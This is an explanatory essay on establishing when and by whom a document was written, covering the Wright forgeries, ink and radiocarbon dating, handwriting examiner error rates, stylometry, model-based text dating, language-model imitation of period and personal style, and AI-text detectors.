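Because one definite anachronism disproves a date, a forger has to get every datable detail right, and corrections can leave more evidence of forgery. Wright's edited files had blank lines where he had removed references to later articles, and the deleted drafts showed what he had changed. During the trial he forged an email to explain away signs of forgery in some accounting records, and the court then had to consider the email as well.

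Several anachronisms are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent, and the same is true of detector results. Newer fonts and newer Microsoft code are not independent, because saving a file in a newer version of Word can add both. The Grammarly timestamp, Wright's online post and the contents of his finished dissertation are separate sources of evidence, and no ordinary accident would explain all three.

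The evidence was weaker for a page of handwritten minutes that Wright dated to August 2007. COPA obtained the printer's proof for the notepad, which was from November 2009, but on the last day of the trial Wright's barrister produced an archived web page from July 2009 that already advertised such a pad. The judge was willing to assume that the pad was available in 2008, and he wrote that it might have been unsafe to call the minutes a forgery if they had stood alone. He found them to be forged because of Wright's other forgeries, and because the notes named the month of the White Paper's release more than a year ahead. This reasoning was sensible for Wright, but it would not apply to someone with no history of forgery.

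### What case reports leave out

Case reports cover only forgeries that were discovered, so they can't show what share of forgeries examiners miss, however many are collected. They also don't give a false alarm rate, which would require examining a large sample of genuine old files and counting how many had suspicious traces. Wright claimed in court that he had never seen a file more than five years old with pristine metadata, and then had to accept that the White Paper itself was pristine. One such file disproves a claim that all old files have messy metadata, but it doesn't show how common messy metadata is. Without these rates, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for a trace such as an implausible editing time.

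The forgeries that come to light are probably the easier ones to catch. Simkins notes that the judge considered most of Wright's "clumsy". Few documents ever receive as much attention as his did, and a company buying a million essays couldn't examine them this closely. COPA could pay for six reports from Madden and call software developers as witnesses, and the court could order Wright to hand over his editing history. Even then, the judge had to limit the number of allegations to keep the case manageable, according to *COPA's Allegations of Forgery*, another chapter of the judgment.

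It may not even have the files. If the broker pastes the beekeeping essay into an email as plain text, this strips out its fonts, editing time, account identifiers and hidden timestamps. An honest seller who does this unintentionally destroys her best evidence.

A few traces survive copying. One of Wright's supposed early drafts lacked hyphens in words exactly where lines break in the published White Paper, a side effect of converting text from a PDF. Another document used the Bitcoin term "UTXO", which a Bitcoin developer testified he first saw in June 2012. But an examiner can spot such missing hyphens only if she has the source to compare, and many essays contain no datable word or fact. A trusted timestamp from 2008 could have settled the date of an early draft without this work, but a writer has to obtain it at the time.

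## Laboratory tests of ink, paper and handwriting

Laboratories can test the ink, paper and handwriting of a document. This helps because a handwritten page has no metadata or editing history, and its wording may give no clue to its date. Suppose the schoolteacher's beekeeping essay turns up as six sheets in blue ballpoint, dated June 2015. A chemist can try to estimate how long the ink has been on the paper, a radiocarbon laboratory can estimate when the plants in the paper grew, and a handwriting examiner can compare the writing with the teacher's letters.

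### Three approaches to dating ink

*Minimum requirements for application of ink dating methods based on solvent analysis* (Weyermann, Almog and colleagues, 2011) describes three approaches to dating ink. One is to look for stable ingredients that manufacturers introduced at a known time. This gives an earliest possible date, as the paper whitener did for the Hitler diaries, however the document was stored. It requires a large reference collection, because manufacturers mostly keep their formula changes secret. In 2011 only the US Secret Service and the Bavarian state police had reported having extensive collections. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts the Secret Service's library at more than 9,500 inks. A US programme that began in the mid-1970s added chemical tags to inks and changed them every year, which would have made dating easy, but it covered only a fraction of the market.

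Absolute ageing means estimating an ink's age from how it has changed. When the ink reaches the paper, its dyes begin to fade, its resins begin to harden, and its solvents begin to evaporate or soak into the sheet. Solvents disappear quickly and dyes change more slowly, so the period a test can cover depends on which ingredient it measures.

Relative ageing shows only the order in which entries were written. The entries must be in the same ink, on the same type of paper, and stored under the same conditions, so that any difference between them comes from time alone. Diaries and ledgers often meet these conditions. *Dating of Ballpoint Pen Ink* (Hofer, 2004) describes 29 pages of a cash book with numbered and dated entries in blue ballpoint. Investigators suspected that someone had written the entries over a short period and backdated them, so the document laboratory of the Zurich cantonal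 police compared the inks. Once an ink has stopped changing, however, an entry from 2005 and one from 2010 can look the same.

### The solvent-loss test

Most recent work on absolute ageing concerns phenoxyethanol, a solvent in more than 80% of ballpoint inks. Gentle heat can drive a lot of phenoxyethanol out of fresh ink. In old ink, most of the solvent has already gone, and the resin and paper retain the rest. The test therefore measures how much solvent heating can still remove.

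In the version that Gaudreau and Brazeau developed at the Canada Border Services Agency, the chemist punches twenty dots, each a millimetre wide, out of the ink line. She puts neighbouring dots into alternate sets, so that both sets of ten contain about the same amount of ink. She heats one set at 70 °C for two hours and leaves the other alone. Then she extracts the phenoxyethanol from each set with a tiny amount of liquid and measures it by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separate the compounds and identify them. If P is the amount in the unheated set and P_T the amount in the heated set, then

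R = 100% × (P − P_T) / P

Suppose the unheated dots contain 8.0 nanograms and the heated ones 3.6. The loss is 4.4 nanograms, so R = 4.4 / 8.0 = 55%. Gaudreau and Brazeau take an R of at least 50% to mean that the ink is less than 150 days old, and an R of at least 25% to mean that it is less than 300 days old. By their scheme, this line is less than five months old, and a date of June 2015 on the page would be false.

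A high R gives an earliest possible date for the writing, which can expose a recent forgery. Many inks lose their solvent within weeks, so a low R supports no conclusion and the test can't confirm that a document is old.

### What can upset the reading

The ink's formula matters most. In *A comparative study of ballpoint ink ageing parameters using GC/MS*, Koenig, Magnolon and Weyermann followed three inks for about a year. The Bavarian state police supplied the inks, having chosen one that ages slowly, one that ages at a medium rate and one that ages fast. The slow ink started at an R of 70% and was still near 59% after a year, so the 50% threshold would have dated a year-old line to the past five months. The fast ink had an R of only 36% after one day, so the same test would not have identified a day-old forgery in that ink as recent.

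The thickness of the line also has an effect, since a writer who presses harder puts down more ink. Koenig and colleagues drew lines with controlled pen pressure. Two minutes later, the lines drawn at 350 grams contained five times as much phenoxyethanol as those drawn at 100 grams. The gap narrowed with time, but after 98 days R was still 28% for the heavy lines and 18% for the light ones, on opposite sides of the 25% threshold. In a handwritten letter such as "o", solvent also spreads into the loop from all sides, so a centimetre of curved line can contain more solvent than a centimetre of straight line.

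Evidence is mixed on whether the type of paper affects ink dating. The ink chemist Valery Aginsky reported that it made a negligible difference, but published no details. Bügler and colleagues at the Bavarian laboratory found that it made a large difference to their method. In their French-language review *La datation des encres*, Koenig and Weyermann describe lower readings on recycled and treated papers just after writing, and no difference between two ordinary copy papers over 190 days.

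Storage is probably the most worrying factor, because an examiner rarely knows where a document has been kept. A steady flow of air speeds up drying and a sealed container stops it. Some reports found that ink ages faster in plastic sleeves, but more recent tests by an international group of laboratories suggest that a sleeve can slow ageing drastically. Solvent can also move from fresh ink into neighbouring sheets. Weyermann and colleagues cite measurements in which more solvent had migrated than was left in a two-week-old stroke. A page from 2015 could therefore pick up solvent from a newly signed letter placed on top of it. Chemists check for this by testing blank paper near the ink, and Koenig and Weyermann think the risk is low because this paper is generally clean. But they found no research on how long the contamination lasts.

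These errors can harm honest people. Weyermann and colleagues give the example of an old signature that might wrongly test as fresh if it was stored in a plastic cover, in a cold, damp room with other inked papers.

### Attempts at replication

There had already been one controversy over replicating ink-dating results. In the 1980s and 1990s, examiners estimated an ink's age from how easily they could extract its dyes, but several researchers who tried to reproduce the published results called the methods unreliable. Speckin, a practitioner, assessed the techniques and found them all useful, though he said they took considerable practice and experience.

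The solvent methods, which were supposed to be better, have also had problems with reproducibility. J. Andrasko presented a modified solvent-loss test that could supposedly recognise ink up to four to six months old, but told colleagues in 2003 that it was unreliable and not reproducible. Koenig and colleagues compared four measures of solvent ageing and found R the least reproducible, although it was meant to cancel out the effect of uneven ink lines. Repeat readings varied by about 12% of their average when the ink was five days old, and by 38% at 200 days. By then the heated and unheated samples contain similar, small amounts of solvent, so a small error in either changes R a lot.

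The most direct check of the published threshold is *Ink dating part II* (Koenig and Weyermann, 2017), which measured lines from 25 ballpoint inks at ages from 4 to 304 days. The 50% threshold correctly identified 30% of the samples under 150 days old and wrongly flagged 5% of the older ones. The false alarms came from three inks, at 165, 227 and 274 days. On these figures, a reading of 50% or more is about six times as probable for an ink under 150 days old as for one between 165 and 304 days old. That is useful evidence, but far too weak to justify telling a court that the ink must be less than 150 days old.

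Setting a better threshold was hard. A common rule, the average plus three standard deviations, gave a threshold of R = 105%, which no ink can reach. Raising the threshold to 60% removed the false alarms but reduced the detection rate to 9%. A simpler measure, the difference in nanograms between the unheated and heated samples, detected 20% with no false alarms. However, Koenig and Weyermann chose that cut-off using the same 25 inks, so it needs a test on new ones. Other laboratories have also had to change their thresholds. The 25% threshold for 300 days later became 35% for 18 months, and an earlier experiment had found values of 35% and 38% in seven-year-old ink.

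Weyermann and colleagues want chemists to report likelihood ratios instead of thresholds. Their worked example uses D, a related measure of how heating changes the ease of extracting the solvent. Aginsky had reported an average D of 7.56% (standard deviation 1.13) for ink eight months old and 1.25% (standard deviation 0.85) for ink 24 months old. From these figures, Weyermann and colleagues calculate that a reading of 5% is 188 times as probable for the younger ink. But they entered the standard deviations into the formula as if they were variances (squared standard deviations), and the correct ratio is about 970. Neither ratio is very reliable, because a reading of 5% is more than four standard deviations above the older ink's average, and measurements from 30 pens can't show how often such extreme values occur.

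Aginsky argues in his defence that these procedures are delicate and have many stages, so other chemists may fail to reproduce them because they carry them out wrongly. He also passed an outside test for the Israel Police, in which he correctly judged all six inks, aged between one and twelve months, and Russian courts had accepted his conclusions many times. Weyermann and colleagues answer that a method isn't robust if competent colleagues can't reproduce it. They add that a test on six samples of undisclosed preparation, sorted with two broad thresholds, doesn't show how the method performs on real documents. It is also hard to see how a court's acceptance could validate a procedure that, by Aginsky's account, other chemists may find too difficult to repeat.

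The dispute reached an American court in *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg*, a lawsuit over the ownership of Facebook. In an expert declaration for the plaintiff, Stewart attached a 2008 paper on artificial ageing from the Berlin police laboratory and a critique of it by Weyermann and two colleagues. The Berlin chemists had analysed 13 inks but shown results for only three, from single measurements. The critics noted that the same reading on one of the curves would fit ink about 0, 30, 190 or 750 days old.

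Several laboratories have since adopted a method from Bügler and colleagues, who heat one sample to 90 °C and then to 200 °C and calculate what share of the solvent comes off at the lower temperature. A share above 10% indicates fresh ink, but a lower share is inconclusive. About half the inks they studied aged too fast for the method, and in office documents it works for only three or four months. *Dating Water-Based Inks on Documents* (2017) extends solvent-loss dating to some rollerball inks by measuring a different solvent. But Koenig and Weyermann still found no method that the whole field accepts, and they consider ink dating reliable enough for court only in very specific cases.

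### Radiocarbon dating of paper and parchment

Radiocarbon dating estimates the age of the sheet, not the ink. Plants take in carbon from the air, including a little radioactive carbon-14, and animals get it by eating plants. After death they take in no more, and half of the remaining carbon-14 decays about every 5,730 years. The fraction left after t years is (1/2)^(t/5730), so parchment from a calf that died 600 years ago still has about 93% of its original carbon-14. The proportion in the air has varied over time, so laboratories correct for this using tree rings of known age. The correction is especially difficult for material from about 1650 to 1950, because one measurement can match several periods.

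More recent material is easier to date because atmospheric nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and early 1960s nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere. The level peaked around 1963 and 1964 and has fallen since, as the oceans and plants absorbed the excess and fossil fuels added carbon with almost no carbon-14. If the paper of a letter dated 1925 contains clearly more carbon-14 than the air did before the tests, the letter is a forgery. Most levels above the pre-test level match two dates, one before the peak and one after it, so the laboratory needs other evidence to choose between them. The newest material is harder to distinguish from old material because the carbon-14 level in the air is now roughly what it was before the tests.

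Wood-pulp paper is hard to date by radiocarbon because each tree ring preserves carbon from the year it grew. A sheet made in 2015 may contain wood from the 1970s and the 2000s. Cotton paper is easier to date because the plant grows in a single season, but the paper may be made from cloth that had already been in use for years.

Even a perfect result would date the death of the plant or animal and not the writing. The Vinland Map, which purports to be a fifteenth-century map showing part of North America, is a well-known example. Radiocarbon dating placed its parchment in the first half of the fifteenth century. In 2021 Yale University, which owns the map, announced that its ink contained a titanium compound first used in inks in the 1920s. Someone had drawn it on old parchment. (Researchers have also built models that combine radiocarbon dates with handwriting style, which brings the estimate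 closer to the act of writing.)

### How often handwriting examiners are right

The handwriting experts hired by *Stern* failed partly because their comparison samples were forged. The largest blind test of the profession, reported in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022), gave 86 practising examiners reliable samples and measured how often they were right. Each examiner was assigned 100 comparisons over about ten months. Each comparison set one questioned text, usually half a page, against one to five samples from a known writer. The writer was the same in 44 of the comparisons and different in 56, but the examiners didn't know the proportions. The different writers had similar handwriting, and ten of the pairs were twins. Examiners worked from scanned images and chose one of five conclusions, from "written" to "not written".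 The table shows their first answers to each comparison.

| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by the known writer | 1.1% | 29.6% |

Dividing 54.0 by 3.1 gives a likelihood ratio of about 17 for "written", and the ratio for "probably written" is about 7. These are averages over examiners and over pairs chosen to be difficult, so the ratio would be higher if the alternative writer's handwriting were very different, and lower for twins. Examiners wrongly answered "written" for 8.7% of the twin comparisons and 2.5% of the other comparisons between different writers. One pair of twins misled examiners 23 times, counting repeat tests, and the examiners had rated 19 of those comparisons easy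 or very easy.

To measure repeatability, Hicklin and colleagues gave 65 examiners some of the same comparisons again without telling them. In 620 repeats, the examiners chose the same conclusion 68% of the time, came within one step of it 92% of the time, and completely reversed themselves 1% of the time. Two different examiners chose the same conclusion 40% of the time, although most disagreements were about confidence rather than who the writer was. When one examiner wrongly concluded "written", a second examiner made the same error in 7.9% of pairings, so an independent check should catch most such errors. Skill varied among the 86 examiners, with eight making more than half of the wrong "written" conclusions and 44 making none.

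Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that the 3.1% understates examiners' errors. He would leave out inconclusive answers and count a wrong "probably written" as an error, because a jury may treat it much like a definite answer. He calculates 8.2% on that basis, and 9.1% for examiners who finished every comparison. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, correct the 8.2% to 9.3% but reject treating any single number as the error rate. They add that examiners could not choose which comparisons to skip. Both calculations are legitimate for different uses. A court can give "probably written" less weight than "written", but a buyer who accepts every essay marked with either answer should use the higher figure.

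The study included no signatures or disguised writing, though both are common in disputes. A newer study, *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability to distinguish genuine, disguised and simulated signatures*, addresses this gap. Examiners did better than novices on signatures of medium and high complexity but not on simple ones. Their sensitivity for disguised signatures, which people write so that they can deny them later, was only 11%. The experiment wasn't meant to estimate error rates in casework, but it suggests that the figures for natural handwriting shouldn't be applied to a signature that its owner may have disguised.

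### Did the person who held the pen compose the words?

Handwriting is evidence of who wrote a text down, but that person may not have composed it. Secretaries and schoolchildren taking dictation write down other people's sentences, and a chatbot's sentences are no harder to copy. If a teacher asked a chatbot for an essay on beekeeping and copied it out by hand, an examiner would be right to name her as the writer, even though the chatbot composed it.

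Machines can also write with real pens. Autopens, which reproduce a stored signature, have signed letters for American presidents for decades. In 2022 Simon & Schuster offered refunds to people who had paid $599 for copies of a Bob Dylan book sold as hand-signed, after buyers compared the signatures and found that a machine had made them. A pen plotter, which draws from a computer file, can write a whole essay in ordinary ballpoint. Identical letters or unnaturally even pressure may reveal a simple machine, but software can vary both. People wrote all the samples in the test by Hicklin and colleagues, so its error rates don't show how well examiners would recognise a plotter's work.

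A working draft is better evidence than a clean copy that the writer composed the text. Deleted sentences, insertions between the lines and changes of pen suggest that the writer was developing the text on the page, and relative ink dating might show that the corrections came later. This evidence is not conclusive, because a writer could also ask a chatbot for false starts and copy them by hand.

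Physical evidence could still prove human origin indirectly if it showed that the page existed before machines could write such an essay. The ink and radiocarbon tests can't provide that latest possible date. A high solvent reading would show that the supposed 2015 essay is recent, while a low one would be compatible with both 2015 and 2024. Old paper or an ink discontinued in 2016 would prove little, because people can use either one years after it was made. The solvent tests also destroy some of the ink, and all these tests require the original sheets, which a company that buys the essay as a text file doesn't have.

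## Estimating date and author from language

The wording of a text is evidence of its date and author, even when the text is a digital file with no ink or paper to examine. Vocabulary changes over the decades, and people differ in small habits they hardly notice. A single word can expose a false date, as "satraps" did in the Donation of Constantine. Most texts contain no word that decisive, so researchers also measure hundreds of weaker signs at once.

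### Words that belong to a period

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, uses the ferrite rod antenna as an example of an anachronism. It did not exist until the 1940s, so a radio handbook that explains its advantages can't be from 1924. Changes of meaning are easier to overlook. In 1900 a farmer who broadcast something was scattering seed, and the radio sense came about twenty years later. Some spellings have a known starting date. A German reform of 1996 replaced "daß" with "dass", so "dass" in a Munich letter dated 1985 needs an explanation. A later typist may have modernised the spelling, in which case the anachronism dates only the copy.

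Most wording only makes one period more probable than another. An 1888 medical textbook in *Chronologic* explains that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". A present-day language model answered the same question by calling the heart's contraction the "primary driver" of blood flow. The words "primary" and "driver" both existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" is rare before 1960, while "real cause" was much more common in the nineteenth century.

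The ideas in a text can also help date it. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) collected passages from 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. An encyclopedia entry from those years treats Alsace as part of Germany. A 1913 description of sunrise on the moon is full of rich colours, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. A forger who checks every word in a historical dictionary could still describe the moon as it appears in later photographs.

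### Comparing habits with Burrows's Delta

Stylometry, the statistical comparison of writing styles, relies on words like "the" and "of", which software that sorts texts by topic usually discards. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that these words are useful because they reveal little about the subject but a lot about how a writer builds sentences. In the 1960s Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such words to study the Federalist Papers, American political essays of the 1780s, some of disputed authorship. Alexander Hamilton, for example, wrote "upon" far more often than James Madison did.

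The literary scholar John Burrows published the most widely used measure, Delta, in 2002. Suppose either the schoolteacher or the broker's cousin wrote the beekeeping essay, and the buyer has long, undisputed samples from both. An analyst counts common words in the essay, the samples, and a reference collection by many other writers. The collection shows how much each word's frequency normally varies. The figures below are invented and give occurrences per 1,000 words.

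| Word | Standard deviation in reference collection | Essay | Teacher | Cousin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| the | 8 | 58 | 62 | 46 |
| and | 4 | 30 | 26 | 31 |
| but | 1.5 | 7 | 6.4 | 4 |
| which | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

For each word, the analyst takes the gap between the essay and the candidate and divides it by the standard deviation. For "the", the teacher's gap is 4 / 8 = 0.5 and the cousin's is 12 / 8 = 1.5. Delta is the average over all the words:

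Teacher: (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.60

Cousin: (1.5 + 0.25 + 2.0 + 2.5) / 4 = 1.56

The teacher's Delta is smaller, so her style is closer to the essay's, although the cousin's use of "and" matches it better. Without the division, "the" would dominate the result simply because it is so common. In the general formula, p is a word's frequency in a text, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in the collection, and n is the number of words compared:

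z = (p − μ) / σ

Δ = (1/n) × Σ |z(essay) − z(candidate)|

The mean cancels out when one z is subtracted from the other, which is why the table doesn't need it.

Real studies use many more words. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) tested versions of Delta on 639 Russian literary works by 89 authors, and the best versions gave stable results with 500 to 2,000 words. But the works also clustered by period, so two texts may be close because they come from the same decade. The reference collection also affects the result because it determines the standard deviations, and Pronin and Kazartsev suggest restricting the collection to one period or genre. Analysts also have to decide which words to leave out. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) drops pronouns, whose frequency depends heavily on who narrates a novel,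 and words that appear in too few of the texts.

Delta always finds a nearest candidate, even if none of the candidates wrote the text. If a neighbour or a chatbot wrote the beekeeping essay, Delta would still rank either the teacher or the cousin as closer. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) cites a 2009 survey in which Koppel, Schler and Argamon considered attribution broadly solved for a fixed list of candidates with ample text, but still hard for open lists, comparisons across genres and very short texts.

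Text length also matters in this example. At a rate of 7 per 1,000 words, "but" would appear about twice in a 300-word essay. One more "but" would raise the rate by 3.3 per 1,000, more than two standard deviations, so the measured rate would reflect little except chance.

Other methods compare more than word counts. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a small language model from scratch on the works of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported Ruth Plumly Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth Oz book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name.

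Forensic linguists often look for rare combinations of ordinary expressions. Twelve expressions linked the Unabomber's manifesto to writings by Ted Kaczynski. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably" among them. Each is common, but few people use all twelve. Linguists call a person's particular set of language habits an idiolect.

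### How closely software can date a text

The largest tests of date prediction come from ancient inscriptions. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes Ithaca, a system trained on 78,608 Greek inscriptions. Its estimates were on average 29.3 years from the date ranges that historians had assigned, with a median of 3 years, so most were very close and a minority were far off. People who dated the texts from personal names alone missed by 144.4 years on average, but experts would use much more than names, so this figure is a poor guide to how Ithaca compares with them.

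Aeneas, the successor for Latin, draws on more than 176,000 inscriptions. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that its dates fall an average of 13 years from historians' date ranges. It also describes a trial in which 23 historians worked on 60 inscriptions. Whalen, a reporter for The Debrief, gives the historians' dating error as 31 years without help and 14 with Aeneas, so historians using Aeneas were no more accurate at dating than Aeneas alone. AIhub's *AI for the ancient world* (2025) notes that Aeneas does better for periods with more inscriptions and more secure dates.

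These errors are distances from a range, and an estimate anywhere inside the range counts as correct. The ranges are also historians' judgements, which can be wrong. Assael and colleagues removed a group of disputed Athenian decrees from the training data and then had Ithaca date them. Its estimates were on average 5 years from the dates proposed by recent scholarship, compared with 27 years for the old labels. This is impressive, but it shows agreement with scholars rather than with a known date.

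Enoch, a system for dating the Dead Sea Scrolls, uses the shapes of letters rather than wording. In *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis*, Popović, Dhali and colleagues (2025) trained it on images of 24 radiocarbon-dated scrolls. When they held out each scroll in turn, Enoch's estimates differed from the radiocarbon dates by 27.9 to 30.7 years on average, depending on how they treated minor peaks in the radiocarbon results. They then applied it to 135 undated scrolls, and the team's handwriting specialists judged 79% of the estimates realistic.

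That 79% is weak support, because members of the team were judging their own system's answers after seeing them. Popović and colleagues compare it with a 5% chance of picking the right 25-year period at random, but a specialist may accept dates across a much wider span as realistic. The specialists' rejections are also hard to interpret, since the radiocarbon dates tend to be older than traditional handwriting estimates.

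For modern English, Underwood and colleagues trained a dating model for *Chronologic* on 66,000 short passages, 2,000 from each decade from the 1700s to the 2020s. On unseen passages from 1831 to 1930, its error score, which penalises both wrong and overly vague estimates, was 16.7 years. Even if the model worked equally well on recent prose, an error of that size would make it useless to someone buying human text, who needs to tell 2015 from 2024.

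All these systems date a text by its style, which can be older than the text itself, and more training data would not fix this. A woman who learned to write in the 1950s may still write in the style of that decade in 2026. Aeneas would probably assign a Roman date to a new stone carved with formulas copied from a genuine Roman inscription.

### Faking period prose with a model

In their 2025 experiments, Underwood and colleagues first prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to continue passages from books published from 1905 to 1914, giving it up to twenty examples of period prose. A model that estimates when text was written placed most of the results in the twenty-first century. Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, worked much better. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples, a smaller model produced continuations with nearly the same spread of estimated dates as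 the real books.

Human experts were harder to fool. When shown four answers to the same question, they picked the real period passage 56% of the time, a fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and an unmodified model's answer 14% of the time. The fine-tuning used about 200 passages and cost $29.50. An examiner's task is usually harder, because she has one suspect document and no genuine version to compare it with. Experts who judged answers in isolation found it very difficult, and accepted 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers as plausible for 1914.

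*Chronologic* adds a second detector, which separates authentic prose of the period from imitations by language models. Underwood and colleagues trained it on 29,000 genuine passages and on imitations that many models produced by paraphrasing real texts, continuing them or filling gaps in them. The detector was right on 88.1% of unseen passages, and on 90.1% when the imitations came from models absent from its training. If it errs equally often on both kinds of text, the 88.1% accuracy gives either verdict a likelihood ratio of about 7, which is useful for deciding which documents to examine first but far short of proof.

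They then used both detectors to score text that various models wrote when given a historical setting. A positive dating error means the prose sounded too modern on average. An authenticity score of 100 means the detector's scores for a model's answers were distributed like its scores for genuine passages.

| Model | Average dating error, years | Authenticity score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 5.7 |
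| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.0 | 23.7 |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 12.6 | 32.1 |

A forger with GPT-6 Astra can therefore match the language of the right decade without any special training, so a dating model is no longer much protection. The authenticity detector still flags text from the unmodified models. But fine-tuning on 340 examples raised GPT-4.1's score from 11.9 to 88.4, so Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the measure much weight. (The 88.4 is not an accuracy figure, unlike the 88.1%.) An examiner can treat a flag as a reason to look further, but a pass is very weak evidence of authenticity if the forger could have fine-tuned a model.

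However, fine-tuning lowered GPT-4.1's score for filling gaps in period passages from 65.6 to 38.9, and its score for knowledge and inference from 68.9 to 62.7. The examiner should therefore check whether the facts and argument fit the period, as well as the style. Unmodified models tend to caricature the past, with misplaced "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women. In one informal trial, Claude Opus 5 correctly picked out two fakes among four sentences about sleeves, supposedly from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It noticed that one of the fakes didn't name a fabric or a type of sleeve, although a real fashion writer would have named both. But a forger can ask the same model for criticism and revise until it finds no more faults.

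A forger could also use a model trained only on old text. Talkie-1930 was trained on writing from before 1931, and the 2025 experiments included GPT-1914, trained on books from 1880 to 1914 at an estimated cost of $1,440. GPT-1914 wrote less coherently than GPT-4o, but its prose can't contain a word coined in 1950, so the forger doesn't have to do research to avoid such anachronisms.

### Imitating a person or hiding one

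Forging a particular person's writing also requires reproducing that person's habits, and the evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggled to pick up the implicit style of ordinary writers from a few samples. Mikros reports that GPT-4o's imitations of literary authors resembled one another but could still be distinguished statistically from the real authors' work. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), by Zeng and Nini, similarly found that GPT-4o's imitations of chosen individuals, produced with several kinds of prompt, did not get past established verification systems, which test whether two texts have the same author.

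More deliberate attacks have done better. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) contrasts Zeng and Nini's result with *Masks and Mimicry* (2025), in which Alperin and colleagues used open models to rewrite texts strategically. The rewriting hid the true author in up to 92% of attempts and passed as the target author in up to 78%, though typical rates may be lower. Hiding is probably easier because the text only has to move away from the author's own style, whereas impersonation has to match someone else's.

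The reassuring results may already be out of date, because many of them come from GPT-4o. In *Chronologic*, GPT-4o's period prose sounded 79 years too modern, whereas GPT-6 Astra's was only 4 years off. Imitating a decade is a different task from imitating a particular schoolteacher, but GPT-4o's failures may not apply to current models. Mikros also cites work showing that fine-tuning on a small body of one author's writing can produce convincing imitations.

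If the style of the beekeeping essay doesn't match the teacher's letters, that would be weak evidence that someone else composed it, because a chatbot may have polished her draft and removed her habits. A match would be better evidence that she wrote it, but a model fine-tuned on those letters could also produce one.

### Mixed texts and the standard of proof

If a person and a model each wrote part of a document, an analyst can look for changes of style between successive passages. Mikros cites experiments in which language models detected such changes at sentence level better than older methods did. However, a change of topic can look like a change of author, and if the writers alternate often, the passages may be too short to compare. There may also be no boundary to find if the person edited the model's sentences.

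Courts have reason to be cautious about identifying authors from language. Under *Daubert* (1993) and *Kumho Tire* (1999), American federal judges consider whether a method is testable, whether other experts have reviewed it, whether it has a known error rate and controlling standards, and whether the field accepts it. A good average on novels does not establish the error rate for a 900-word essay. Mikros cites a system that chose correctly among ten authors about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs, but this figure doesn't measure how often it would name an innocent person when the real author is not among the ten. He also describes a comparison in which the same authors wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution was significantly more accurate in English.

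Mikros recommends testing methods on texts of the same genre as the disputed one and treating AI involvement as a competing hypothesis. In the beekeeping case, the analyst would have to compare the teacher with both the cousin and a chatbot the teacher had prompted. This requires sample essays from current models, which the analyst can generate easily, but the analyst would have to repeat the work as new models appear.

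As with the Hitler diaries, the comparison samples need checking too, because the teacher may have written some of her letters with a chatbot's help. Letters that an archive received before such chatbots existed would be safer, although her style may have changed since she wrote them.

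## AI-text detectors: theoretical limits and controlled tests

An AI-text detector tests only whether a language model produced the wording of a text, so unlike authorship comparison, it doesn't need samples of a person's known writing. It calculates a score from the finished text and compares that score with a threshold to reach a verdict. This makes detectors the cheapest test of human origin and the only one that a company could easily run on a million essays.

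### Scoring predictability and training a classifier

AI-text detectors have two main designs. The first uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token. Anyone with a model can run a text through it and look up how probable each token was. Models tend to write tokens to which models assign high probabilities, so the simplest detector averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the text's tokens and treats a high average as evidence of AI.

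A recipe is more predictable than a poem, whoever wrote it, so better versions correct for the subject. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, explain how a well-known one, Fast-DetectGPT, does this. At each position it compares the actual token's log-probability with the average for the tokens the model might have chosen there:

score = (sum of actual log-probabilities − sum of expected log-probabilities) / √(sum of variances)

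Suppose the actual log-probabilities in a 400-token essay add up to −940, the expected ones to −1,000, and the variances to 1,600. The score is the difference, 60, divided by the standard deviation, √1,600 = 40, which gives 1.5. AI text scores higher than human text on average, but someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is classified as AI-written.

The second design is a trained classifier. Its developer collects human texts, asks language models for counterparts on the same subjects, and trains a neural network to tell the two apart. If the subjects didn't match, the network might learn that essays about beekeeping are human and essays about productivity are not. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram was built this way, with AI samples that closely mirror the human ones.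 Its makers also look for human texts that the network wrongly flags as AI-written and train it further on them.

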